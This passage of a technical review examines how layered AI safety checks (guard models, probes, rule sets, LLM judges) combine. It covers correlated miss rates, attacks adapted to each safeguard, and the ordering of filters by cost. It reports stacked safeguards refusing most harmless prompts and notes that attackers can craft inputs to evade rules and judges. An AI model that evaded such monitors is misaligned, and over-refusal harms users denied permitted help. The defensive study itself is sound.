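The researchers also examined 19 layered defenses against prompt injection. In 16, the developers measured each stage by removing it or running it alone. None tried a constant verdict, and only one group stated clearly what happened to the removed stage's cases. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ask developers to report three things for any stage that receives escalated cases:

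- the share of attacks among those cases, and how many harmless ones the stage could release
- what the system did with the cases when the stage was off
- the results with the verdict fixed at "malicious" and at "benign"

They turned the constant-verdict test into an automatic check that developers can run after each change to their software. In a simulation, they disabled the release rule so that the arbitrator's benign verdicts had no effect. The check detected this fault in all 42 evaluation configurations. Comparing overall results with an earlier version detected it in 20, and monitoring the classifier's accuracy detected it in none, because the classifier still worked.

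The code of SafeHarness, the agent security design with safe, unsafe and uncertain labels, has a similar fault. One of its layers calls a language model only after a text pattern has matched, and raises a flag if either the pattern or the model detects an attack. Because the pattern has already matched, the model's verdict can never change the flag. The model also rewrites the text that the agent receives, so it may still have some effect.

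### Auditing live traffic

A test set goes out of date, but live traffic can supply new rows for the matrix. Babu and colleagues describe a method for database filters called drop-profiling. When a filter drops an item, the system has a fixed probability of running the remaining filters on it and recording whether each would also have dropped it. The item stays dropped regardless of the results. The system keeps only recent records, such as the last 10,000, so that its statistics follow changes in the data, and it uses those statistics to reorder the filters.

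An AI company could do the same with blocked requests. The user would still get a refusal, but a random 5% of blocked requests would continue through the other checks. If K comes first, the sample shows how many of K's blocks M and G would also have made. The sample has to be large because only 3 of K's 300 catches in the example are unique. The company would need to follow up about 100 of K's correct blocks to find one unique catch.

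Live requests also arrive without labels, so if K blocks a request that M and G would pass, a person has to decide whether it was a unique catch or a false alarm. To run the output filter on a request that the pipeline has already blocked, the company must let the model answer it. It should do this in an isolated copy that can't act on the outside world or show anyone the answer. Drop-profiling also covers only blocked requests, so the company needs a separate sample of traffic that a screening stage clears or that every check passes.

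Log-only mode is simpler: a check runs and records its verdict, but nothing acts on it. Several cloud providers offer it.

- AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" in which a filter takes no action but reports what it found in a trace. In one example, the trace records violent content, the filter's low confidence, and the fact that it took no action.
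- In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), the company introduced an interface that only detects. Developers choose which safeguards to run at each step of an agent's work, get numerical scores back, and decide for themselves what to block.
- Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* offers an "Inspect only" option for Model Armor, which screens requests to Gemini models. In Google Cloud's programming reference, logging has a separate switch, so a developer who wants an audit should make sure that both are on.
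- Microsoft has an "Annotate only" setting that returns a filter's findings without blocking, but customers need approval to use it. Microsoft's annotations give the type of content and one of four severity levels.

Log-only mode works well for trying out a new check, but it's risky for one that already protects users. If the company put G in log-only mode, 240 of the 1,000 harmful requests would get through instead of 33. It is safer to collect verdicts from all the checks that read the request and then block it if any of them flags it. Users keep the same protection and the company gets a complete row for every request, but it gives up the time and compute that short-circuiting would have saved.

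A log-only check that runs after blocking checks receives only what they let through. Its log can therefore show its catch rate on those inputs, but not the catch rate it would have if it ran alone.

### The cost to harmless users

Measuring what each check adds also means counting the harmless requests that it alone blocks. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş switched off a BARBICAN component that compares inputs with 118 stored patterns. The gateway then missed 258 more attacks and blocked 206 fewer harmless prompts. These counts are similar only because half of the test prompts were attacks. If one request in 1,000 were an attack and the rates stayed the same, the component would stop about 21 more attacks per million requests and block about 16,500 more harmless ones. When the researchers allowed for near-copies among the prompts, the component's effect on the number of correct decisions was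 no longer statistically significant.

In a veto pipeline, adding a check cannot reduce the number of harmless requests blocked, which gives a quick way to test published figures. Ahmed and colleagues report that message screening alone wrongly blocked or altered 5.1% of harmless queries, but all three layers together did so for only 4.8%. They attribute the drop to the source labels, which keep some attacks from reaching the answer audit. But message screening comes first and receives the same queries in both cases, so the full set should stop at least as many. The gap is less than one of the 224 harmless test queries, so it is poor evidence that extra checks reduce false alarms.

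### When to repeat the audit

Changing a check can improve detection on one set of attacks and worsen it on another. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated a pipeline of public classifiers and replaced the first-stage classifier. The share of attacks caught rose from 91% to 94% on their main test set but fell from 94% to 63% on a separate set. False alarms fell on both sets, so a company that tested only on the main set would have seen both measures improve.

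Replacing the main model also changes the matrix, because the model's refusals fill one of the columns. Changes elsewhere in the pipeline can alter it too. BARBICAN's store of attack patterns once contained entries from the test set. In that version, a "benign" verdict from the arbitrator could release 4,735 inputs, 3,309 of them harmless. After the developers removed those entries, a "benign" verdict could release only 147 inputs, all of them attacks. The arbitrator model was the same in both runs, but a measurement of its usefulness from before the cleanup would no longer have applied.

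## Why the number of layers says little about protection

Companies can justify extra layers without an audit by multiplying the checks' miss rates. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, the calculation suggests that only 1% will get past both. A third check of the same quality would bring this down to 0.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example with invented rates. A model refuses 60% of malicious instructions, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get through all three.

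Multiplying the checks' miss rates gives the correct combined rate only if the checks fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the probability of a miss by another. In the company's test, K misses 70% of harmful requests, M misses 30% and G misses 4%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.84%, so all three checks should miss 8.4 in 1,000 harmful requests. The actual number in the verdict matrix is 33.

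### The correction for two checks

Suppose two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂ judge the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact share that both miss:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is zero if they miss independently, positive if they tend to miss the same requests, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two checks. But the company can't use it to predict a joint miss rate, because finding ρ requires running both checks on the same cases.

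M and G both miss 36 of the 1,000 requests, whereas multiplication predicts 12. The formula puts their correlation at 0.27, close to the highest possible value for these two checks, which is 0.31. The limit is that low because G misses only 40 requests, so M and G can't both miss more than 40. When two checks have very different miss rates, even a small correlation can mean that the weaker one adds almost nothing.

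If M's misses were independent of G's, M would catch 28 of the 40 requests that G misses. It catches only 4, but that still improves on G alone. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second check lowers the joint miss rate whenever it blocks anything that the first one lets through.

For three or more checks, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to calculate the joint miss rate. The company has to count the cases that every check misses.

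### Why checks miss the same requests

Two checks can fail together even if they share no code, training data or developer, because some requests are harder to recognize as harmful. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful requests are easy and 100 are hard. Each of two checks misses 2% of the easy requests and 50% of the hard ones, and within each group the checks fail independently.

Out of 1,000 requests, each check on its own misses 18 easy ones and 50 hard ones, a miss rate of 6.8%. Multiplying 6.8% by itself predicts that both checks will miss fewer than 5 of the same requests. But a quarter of the hard requests get past both checks, which makes 25 joint misses before counting any easy ones. The real figure is more than five times the prediction, entirely because the prediction uses one average miss rate for easy and hard requests.

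In general, if two checks have the same chance of missing any given request and otherwise fail independently, then

joint miss rate = p² + the variance of that chance across requests

where *p* is the miss rate of each check. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang traces this explanation to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed in 1985 that varying difficulty alone can make separately written versions of a program fail together. If the requests that are hard for one check are easy for the other, the joint miss rate can fall below the product. This is the main reason to combine checks that work in different ways.

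Checks may also share a weakness. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that the same input can fool both a judge model and the model it checks if they come from the same family. They also give the example of a message in Telugu, an Indian language, written in Latin letters. If neither the input classifier nor the output classifier can read it, having both doesn't help.

Network security has an older and larger set of measurements. Frei (2013), in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, compared 606 pairs of security products using test results from the testing company NSS Labs. Only 19 pairs blocked every attack. In 554 pairs, the share of attacks that both products missed was higher than multiplying their separate miss rates would predict, on average 6.1 times as high. Frei blames this on vendors using the same sources of information about new threats.

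Layering still helped, since the network products missed 5.8% of attacks on average alone and 0.8% in pairs. If their failures had been independent, pairs would have missed about 0.3%. Even pairs that combined different types of product, a firewall and an intrusion-prevention system, missed two to three times as many attacks as they would have if their failures had been independent.

In 2013, NSS Labs tested nine firewalls against 1,711 attacks. The firewalls missed 4% of the attacks on average. If their misses were independent, practically no attack would have got past all nine, but eight did. Every attack that got past at least seven of the firewalls got past all nine, so a company that had installed any seven would have stopped no more of these attacks by adding the other two.

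### Seven safeguards around two models

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether layers around a language model do any better. They stacked seven safeguards, including the filter for improbable text and the anomaly statistic described earlier. Two more are probes, one reading an early stage of the model's computation and one a middle stage, and a fifth is a guard model that reads both prompts and answers. The other two change what the model does. One is a system prompt that instructs it to refuse harmful requests. The other is a voting safeguard that alters some characters in several copies of the prompt, compares the model's responses and returns one from the majority.

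The researchers put these safeguards around two small open models, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7b-chat. They attacked each model with 100 harmful requests in three independent runs, so each success rate is based on 300 attempts. The attacks adapted to the safeguard they faced. The researchers also used a second family of attacks and sent 100 harmless prompts on similar subjects. The table gives the results for Vicuna.

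| Safeguard | Success, first attack family | Success, second attack family | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Voting safeguard | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
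| All except the guard | 57% | not reported | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | not reported | 83% |

Against the first attack family, the guard model provided nearly all the protection. Five of the other safeguards left the attack success rate between 69% and 79%, which is within the margin of error for the undefended model. With all seven safeguards in place, 7 of 300 attempts succeeded, compared with 9 for the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

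The drawback of the other six layers is much clearer. They raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 26% with the guard alone to the 83% mentioned earlier. The refused prompts include 23 that were not refused under any single safeguard. The refusal prompt and the voting safeguard both change how the model responds, and together they produced refusals that neither produced alone. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398. Ordinary users would presumably see fewer refusals, because both test sets favor prompts that look suspicious.

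Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, none of which included the guard. No pair did better than its stronger member alone. For example, attacks succeeded 75% of the time against the two probes together and 73% against the middle probe alone. Six layers without the guard did help, reducing the attack success rate to 57%, from 65% against the voting safeguard alone. On Llama-2, however, the six layers did no better than the refusal prompt alone, with attacks succeeding 6% of the time against the layers and 5% against the prompt.

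Multiplying the attack success rates for the six safeguards would have predicted 14% on Vicuna instead of 57%. Correlation between the safeguards is only part of the error. Each rate also includes the effect of the model's own refusals, so multiplying the six rates counts those refusals six times. Six checks that do nothing would each leave the rate at 74%, but multiplying six rates of 74% gives 16%, which would wrongly suggest that the checks stop most attacks.

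A better estimate is the share of requests on which attacks beat every safeguard separately. For the six layers, this gives 47%, which is still 10 points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to interactions between safeguards, but randomness in the attacks may explain much of them. In two runs against the undefended model, the attacks succeeded on somewhat different requests, with a correlation of 0.62. If each run succeeds on 74% of requests, the formula for two checks implies that both will succeed on only 67%, even with no safeguards present. The estimate for the pair of probes is also 67%, but they let through 75% when the researchers attacked them together.

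### Checks that agree because neither does anything

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts, because separate attacks produce different prompts and can't show whether two safeguards miss the same one. On Vicuna, four of the safeguards rarely changed the response. The improbable-text filter and the early probe let the model's own response through all 800 times, the anomaly statistic 793 times and the middle probe 770 times.

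On these prompts, the failures of the filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1 because neither changed the model's response. The correlation alone could be mistaken for evidence of a shared blind spot, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in every such comparison. If a check's failures match those of the undefended model, the check contributes nothing on those prompts.

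A check that blocks many prompts may still add no protection. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but its failures matched those of the undefended model almost perfectly, because nearly all the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts but stopped many attacks that would otherwise have worked. In the earlier test of three attack classes, it had blocked nothing and looked broken, so that result depended heavily on the prompts.

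The researchers also used the results of the separate attacks to look for pairs of safeguards with a common weakness. Among the 15 pairs without the guard, the correlation between failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. None was clearly above the 0.62 correlation between two runs with no safeguard, so these figures are not strong evidence of shared blind spots.

Much of the agreement arises because some requests are harder to block than others. When the researchers controlled for how often each request succeeded against undefended Vicuna, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17, a drop of 71%. On Llama-2 the drop was 34%. The remaining correlation could have several sources, including the AI grader that scored the answers. One of the researchers replaced some of the grader's labels by hand, which raised success rates by up to 6 points, but the results still showed no sign of a pair with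 an unusual shared weakness.

The four inactive checks may still be useful in other settings. The researchers set the thresholds of the filters and probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, and more sensitive settings might have caught more attacks but caused more false refusals. Both models also date from 2023 and are tiny by current standards. The study is better evidence that a count of layers can mislead than of how well a current provider's safeguards work.

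### How many independent layers a stack is worth

Yang tested five checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. The test set had 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One check was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus.

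The rules missed 78 of the 560 harmful actions, Haiku missed 76 and Opus missed 61. If misses were independent, the rules and Opus would both miss about 8 of the same actions, and they actually shared 7. Haiku and Opus would also share about 8, but they shared 35. This difference can't be predicted from the individual miss rates, which are almost the same for the two pairs.

Yang converts such results into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, which is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. The calculation has two steps. The first finds the geometric mean of the solo miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of their product. The second asks how many independent layers with that average miss rate would let through as much as the real stack:

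equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

The geometric mean of the miss rates for Haiku and Opus is 12.2%. Two independent layers with that miss rate would let through 1.5% of harmful actions. Together, Haiku and Opus actually let through 6.3%, which is equivalent to 1.32 independent layers.

If the checks fail independently, the result equals the number of checks. It can be slightly higher if they tend to miss different cases. The lowest possible value is

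floor = ln(lowest solo miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

A stack's value is at its floor, the lowest it can be, when the best check catches everything the others catch. The floor is 1 if all the checks have the same miss rate, and it rises as their miss rates diverge. A value is therefore hard to interpret unless the floor is reported with it.

| Checks | Joint misses, of 560 | Floor | Equivalent layers | If independent |
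|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 2 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.17 | 1.44 | 2 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.13 | 1.65 | 4 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.01 | 1.86 | 2 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 1.06 | 2.09 | 2 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 1.14 | 2.77 | 5 |

Any two judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and one judge were worth about 1.9 to 2.1. The rules and any one judge missed fewer actions than all four judges together.

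Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang later added a DeepSeek model as a judge on two of the three sets of actions, and its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers. The difference between how the rules and the judges work seems to matter more than whether different companies built the judges.

The pattern also held when Yang repeated the test with other versions of the Claude models. Individual judges' results changed a lot, and the number of harmful actions Sonnet approved fell from 95 to 21, mostly because of the different version. But pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

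### What the measure leaves out

K, M and G have a geometric mean miss rate of 20.3% and a joint miss rate of 3.3%. By Yang's measure, they count as 2.14 layers, where the floor is 2.02 and they would count as 3 if they failed independently. The stack is only about 12% of the way from its floor to independence because G catches nearly everything that K and M catch.

The number of equivalent layers describes how independently checks fail, and a high number doesn't mean that a stack protects well. The pair K and M has 1.83 equivalent layers and misses 240 of the 1,000 harmful requests. M and G have only 1.50, but they miss 36. A company that picked the pair with more equivalent layers would let through more than six times as many harmful requests.

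Yang's own results include a similar case. The rules missed 53% of 87 harmful actions involving cloud services and other areas they weren't written for. Their misses may be largely unrelated to the judges' misses, but adding the rules would still leave about half of the harmful actions that a judge lets through. The rules missed only about 6% on the other two sets, partly because developers had used those sets to tune or repair the rules.

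Improving how a check performs alone may not help either. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' solo miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Behind any three of the judges, the pack added no catches, because those judges had already caught every additional action it stopped. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions alone, still added 2 or 3 catches to each group of three judges.

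The successful pack and the crude list show that a vendor's claim of a better catch rate when tested alone is a poor guide to how much a customer will gain. Two examples don't establish a general rule about which improvements will help.

Yang also tried to show that the rules and the judges fail independently, but there were too few joint misses to rule out a substantial connection. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data are compatible with the rules having ten times the odds of missing an action when GPT-5.5 misses it too, but also with the rules being less likely to miss it.

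The rules and the judges each missed most of a further set of 558 risky computer commands from another research team. On this set, the rules combined with one judge were only about halfway between their floor and independence. This fits the shared-difficulty explanation, since many of the commands were hard for both kinds of check.

Finally, nobody in the study adapted an attack to the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write a harmful action that matches none of them, then try to deceive the judge. A value near 2 therefore applies to a fixed set of actions, and a determined attacker might make the same pair much less effective.

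### How counting "review" changes the result

The checks in Yang's study can also return the verdict "review", which passes the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, the three Claude judges for between 2 and 17 each, and the rules for 3. Yang had no data on what human reviewers would decide, so the study reports every result twice, once counting "review" as a catch and once as a miss. The table above counts it as a miss.

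GPT-5.5 is the best judge if "review" counts as a catch, with a miss rate of 1.4%, but an ordinary one if it doesn't, with a miss rate of 9.8%. Adding it to the three Claude judges seems to bring 21 new catches when "review" counts, but 8 of those are requests for review.

Yang found five conclusions that changed in this way, and counting "review" as a catch favored GPT-5.5 every time. Another was whether a judge from a different company fails more independently. Under this generous scoring, pairs that include GPT-5.5 look clearly more independent than pairs of Claude models, but about half of that advantage disappears under the stricter scoring. The comparison between the rules and a large panel of judges also changes. Under the generous scoring, all four judges together miss 5 actions, fewer than the rules miss when combined with any single judge except GPT-5.5.

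Whether "review" should count as a catch or a miss depends on what happens after an action is flagged. If trained staff look at every flagged action before it runs, "review" stops the action for the moment. But the staff are then another check with their own miss rate, and the company needs to test them too. If the software carries on when nobody answers, "review" is a miss. A published count of catches is hard to interpret unless the developer explains which of these applies.

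### When another layer is worth adding

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that a company with a limited budget may do better to build one very secure layer than several weak ones, because an attacker skilled enough to beat one weak layer may beat many of them with little extra effort.

Another commenter, zeshen, replies that safety engineers add a second barrier because even one that looks excellent may fail, not as an excuse for weak barriers. OscarD agrees that several strong layers would be best, but points out that limited resources often force a choice.

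Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show the risk of relying on one strong layer. The guard model would be the obvious choice against the first attack family, because it cut attack success from 74% to 3%. But attacks from the second family succeeded 19% of the time with the guard and 22% with no safeguard, a difference that could be chance. The researchers note that about 81% of these attacks failed against the guard, but 78% also failed against the undefended model.

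The second attack family made only about a thirtieth as many tries per request, so a more persistent attacker can't explain the guard's worse result. The refusal prompt, which had looked useless against the first family, had the best result against the second, at 7%. A company that had tested only the first family would probably have removed it. This is good evidence for keeping different kinds of checks when nobody knows which attacks will come. However, the refusal prompt also made Vicuna refuse 39% of harmless prompts.

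A layer can also be essential because it covers a threat the others can't detect. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an assistant that looks up company documents. If an employee asks an innocent question and the system retrieves a file the employee has no right to see, neither a classifier on the question nor a safety filter on the answer would flag the exchange. Only a check on document access would stop it. The percentages in their example are invented, but the argument depends only on what information each check receives.

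Even a layer that an attacker will eventually beat may be useful. OscarD notes that it can slow the attacker down, increase the resources the attack requires and warn the defenders. A joint miss rate doesn't measure these benefits, and they depend on the company responding to the warning.

More layers make a system harder to understand and give its parts more ways to interfere with each other. For example, only the full stack refused the 23 harmless prompts. A layer might also help an attacker. On one set of 100 prompts for Llama-2, attacks succeeded 53% of the time with the voting safeguard and 42% without it, although this difference could be due to chance. The safeguard returns a majority response, so if most altered copies of a prompt get answers, it can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

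Yang recommends choosing checks that work in different ways and then measuring how they perform together. In that study, adding text rules to each group of three judges produced 17 to 28 more catches, while adding a fourth judge produced 0 to 13 more. For a company that already runs several judges, text rules would be a more promising next layer than another judge, if the rules cover the actions its agents can take.

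## Choosing the order of checks

When the order of the checks doesn't affect which requests the pipeline blocks, the company can choose the order that takes the least work. The amount of work depends on the order because a request that one check blocks never reaches the checks after it. Database engineers have studied the same problem for decades, since a database can stop filtering a record as soon as one filter rejects it.

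### The rule for independent checks

Suppose check *i* costs cᵢ per request and passes a share pᵢ of the requests it receives. The second check runs only on requests that pass the first, the third only on requests that pass both, and so on. If the checks' verdicts are independent, the average cost per request is

c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …

Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove that this cost is lowest when the checks run in increasing order of

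c / (1 − p)

The ratio of a check's cost to 1 − p is its average cost per blocked request, because 1 − p is the share of requests it blocks. A check that costs 2 per request and blocks half of the requests it receives has a ratio of 4.

The proof compares two neighboring checks. Running check 1 first costs c₁ + p₁c₂, and running check 2 first costs c₂ + p₂c₁. Check 1 should therefore go first if

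c₁ + p₁c₂ ≤ c₂ + p₂c₁

Rearranging gives c₁(1 − p₂) ≤ c₂(1 − p₁), which is the same as

c₁ / (1 − p₁) ≤ c₂ / (1 − p₂)

Swapping the two checks doesn't affect the cost of the others, because a share p₁p₂ of the requests passes both in either order. Any order that isn't sorted by the ratio has at least one neighboring pair out of order, and swapping that pair lowers the cost. Repeating such swaps leads to the sorted order, so no other order can cost less.

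Running the cheapest check first can be a mistake. Suppose a phrase list costs 1 unit per request and blocks 1% of requests, while a classifier costs 2 and blocks 50%. With the list first, the average cost is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98. With the classifier first, it is 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.50. Starting with the check that blocks the most requests can be worse still. If a language model costs 100 and blocks 60%, running it before the classifier costs an average of 100.8 per request, while running the classifier first costs 52.

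Paranjape and colleagues also simulated 500 sets of 50 filters, with random costs from 1 to 100 and pass rates from 40% to 100%. Their rule gave the lowest cost every time, as expected, since the simulated filters met the theorem's assumptions. Of the two shortcuts, sorting by cost alone always cost somewhat more than necessary, by a fairly steady amount, while sorting by pass rate alone occasionally led to extreme costs.

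The rule is much older. Alyoubi, Helmer and Wood (2015), in *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule*, treat an equivalent formula as the standard way to order database filters when each filter's processing requirements and pass rate are known exactly. They studied how to order filters when the pass rates are known only as ranges, which is closer to the situation of a company that doesn't know what attacks will come. In one search of old emails, a text filter's pass rate could be anywhere from 3% to 68%. Sorting filters by the midpoints of such ranges gave an order whose worst-case extra processing was 44% higher than that of the most cautious order.

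The company also has to decide whether "cost" means money or time. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared a decision-tree classifier on an ordinary processor with Mamba-130M, a small neural network on a graphics chip. The decision trees cost $2.77 per million requests and took 49 milliseconds per request. Mamba cost $6.80 but took 24 milliseconds. If both blocked the same share of requests, the rule would put the decision trees first to save money or Mamba first to save time.

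### Why overlapping checks need conditional rates

When checks overlap, solo block rates should be used only to choose which check runs first. Each later check should be chosen by how many harmful requests it catches among those the earlier checks miss. On the company's 1,000 harmful requests, the monitor M catches 700 alone and the keyword filter K catches 300. But of the 40 requests that the guard model G misses, K catches 5 and M catches 4. If G runs first and all three checks use the same resources, K should run second.

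The greedy rule starts with the check that has the highest block rate per unit of cost. It then recalculates the other checks' block rates on the remaining requests, picks the next check the same way, and repeats until every check is placed. For independent checks, this gives the same order as sorting by c/(1 − p).

Babu and colleagues give an example in which sorting filters by their solo rates produces a very inefficient order. Suppose the numbers 1 to 100 arrive equally often. Nine identical filters each drop everything above 49, and a tenth drops everything below 50. Sorting by solo rates puts the tenth filter last, because it drops 49% of the numbers and the others drop 51%. A number then goes through 5.4 filters on average. The greedy rule puts the tenth filter second, because after the first filter the other eight have nothing left to drop, and the average falls to 1.49. A company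 with several nearly identical judge models and one different check could make the same mistake if it sorted them by solo rates.

The greedy rule isn't always optimal either. Suppose there are ten harmful requests and three checks that use the same compute per run. Q blocks five of the requests, R blocks the other five, and P blocks six, three from each group. The greedy rule runs P on all ten requests, Q on the remaining four and R on the remaining two, for a total of 16 runs. Running Q on all ten and then R on the remaining five blocks every request in 15 runs, without using P.

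Avoiding such mistakes is hard in general because the value of each check depends on all the checks ahead of it. Babu and colleagues show that the task is equivalent to min-sum set cover, a known problem in which each set covers some items and the aim is to order the sets so that items are covered as early as possible on average. Here the items are requests, and each set contains the requests that one check blocks. Feige, Lovász and Tetali (2002), in *Approximating Min-sum Set Cover*, prove that under the greedy rule the average position at which items are covered is at most four times the optimum. They also prove that guaranteeing any factor below four is NP-hard, like the firewall problems described earlier.

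The greedy rule performs better with realistic numbers of checks. According to Babu and colleagues, its worst case with 20 filters is 2.35 times the optimum, and in their experiments it usually found the best order. Seven checks have only 5,040 possible orders, so a company with a complete verdict matrix can have a computer evaluate every order instead of using the greedy rule.

### How A-Greedy reorders filters

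A change in traffic can make a good order bad. A-Greedy, an algorithm by Babu and colleagues, takes a sample of dropped items and runs the remaining filters on them (drop-profiling). It uses the recent results to keep the filters in greedy order.

In their small example, the numbers 1, 2, 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 and 4 arrive one after another. Each of four filters keeps the numbers on its list and drops all others. Looking up a number in one list counts as one probe. The two 1s pass every filter, but each of the other six numbers is missing from at least one list.

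| Filter | Keeps | Would drop, of the six | Would drop, of the two left after C | Would drop, of the six most recent after 3 and 6 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | – | 3 |
| D | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The order A, B, C, D takes 20 probes. Sorting by solo counts gives C, B, D, A, which takes 18. The greedy rule also starts with C, but then only 7 and 5 are left, and A would drop both, so A moves from last place to second. The resulting order, C, A, B, D, takes 16 probes, the fewest possible.

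Now 3 and 6 arrive. A-Greedy keeps only the six most recent dropped numbers in this example, so it discards the two oldest. D would drop four of the current six and C only three, so A-Greedy moves D to the front. It then recalculates the later positions from the numbers D would pass, 7 and 2. C would drop the 2, A would drop the 7, and B would drop neither. The new order is D, C, A, B.

A single change at the front can require new rates for every position behind it. When two filters are almost equally good, small changes in traffic could make them swap places repeatedly. A-Greedy can prevent this by reordering only when the improvement exceeds a set margin.

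### Ordering filters that use language models

The order of filters now matters more to database companies because some filters call a language model for every record. In *Larch* (2026), Zhao, Han and colleagues give the example of a search for documents that are research papers and discuss database optimization. A language model checks each condition separately, and if a document fails one, the database can skip the other.

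One version of the system predicts how likely each document is to pass each filter, then calculates the order with the lowest expected cost for that document. The predictor is a small neural network. It learns from every answer while the system waits for the next call to the language model, so it adds almost no delay. With ten filters, finding the order takes about 20 milliseconds.

Total token costs were 6% to 30% lower than with earlier ordering methods. In one test, though, much of the benefit seems to have come from stopping early, whatever the order. Zhao and colleagues ran 45 searches on 973 government reports, and each search had an average of six filters that a report had to pass. Running every filter on every report would have taken about 263,000 calls. Stopping at the first rejection, with the filters in a fixed order, took 52,600. The new system took 49,200, and a perfect order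 for each report would have taken 46,000.

Two earlier methods needed about 60,400 calls, more than the fixed order. They first ran every filter on 5% of the reports to estimate the pass rates, which took more calls than the better order saved.

In the four sets of searches where documents had to pass every filter, only 0.3% to 4% of documents did. But nearly all requests in an AI provider's traffic pass every check.

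### How little order saves when attacks are rare

Suppose the company receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the checks never block a harmless one. K costs 0.1 per request, M costs 1 and G costs 20. If the checks run in the order K, M, G, then K runs on all million requests, M on the 999,700 that K passes, and G on the 999,240 that pass both. The table gives the average cost for this mix of requests and for one where every request is harmful.

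| Arrangement | Cost per request, 1 in 1,000 harmful | Cost per request, all harmful |
|---|---|---|
| K, M, G | 21.08 | 5.60 |
| M, K, G | 21.08 | 5.83 |
| G, M, K | 21.10 | 20.04 |
| Every check on every request | 21.10 | 21.10 |

With ordinary traffic, the best order saves less than 0.1% of the compute needed to run every check on everything. Changing how much compute each check uses couldn't make the saving much larger, because requests that pass every check use the same compute in any order. The share of compute saved therefore can't exceed the share of requests that the pipeline blocks. The Anthropic system described earlier would have refused 0.05% of real requests, which suggests that reordering veto checks on such traffic would save almost no compute.

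Order matters much more during a flood of harmful requests. If an attacker's program sends millions of them, the company pays 5.60 for each if K runs first, but 20.04 if G does. Running cheap checks first can keep such a flood from using up the capacity that other users need.

Screening saves far more in ordinary traffic. If M is allowed to clear requests and escalates only 5% of them to G, the average cost per request is 0.1 for K, 1 for M and 0.05 × 20 = 1 for G. The total is about 2.1, a tenth of the previous cost. But G can no longer catch harmful requests that M clears.

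The c/(1 − p) rule produces an unsafe order here if the company treats clears like blocks. M now ends processing for about 95% of requests at a cost of 1, so its ratio is about 1.05. K ends processing for 0.03% at a cost of 0.1, so its ratio is about 333. The rule would put M first and lower the total cost per request from 2.1 to about 2.0, but K would then never check the 95% of requests that M clears. Keeping K first adds about 0.1 to the cost per request and preserves K's catches among those requests.

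*Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (Liskowski, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the combined saving from ordering and screening for a database search with five filters. It assumes that a good order cuts the average number of filters per record from 5 to 1.25, and that the screening model costs 5% as much as the full model and escalates 30% of cases. Ordering alone then cuts the cost to 25% of the original, screening alone to 35%, and both together to about 9%. In safety traffic, nearly every request would still need all five checks, so only the saving from screening would remain.

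These are worked examples, not measurements, and the figure for ordering has weak support. Liskowski and colleagues justify the fourfold cut with results from *Larch*, but those results measure how much closer the system came to the perfect order, not how many calls it avoided. A fourfold cut is plausible when almost every record fails, though the government reports suggest that most of it would come from stopping early.

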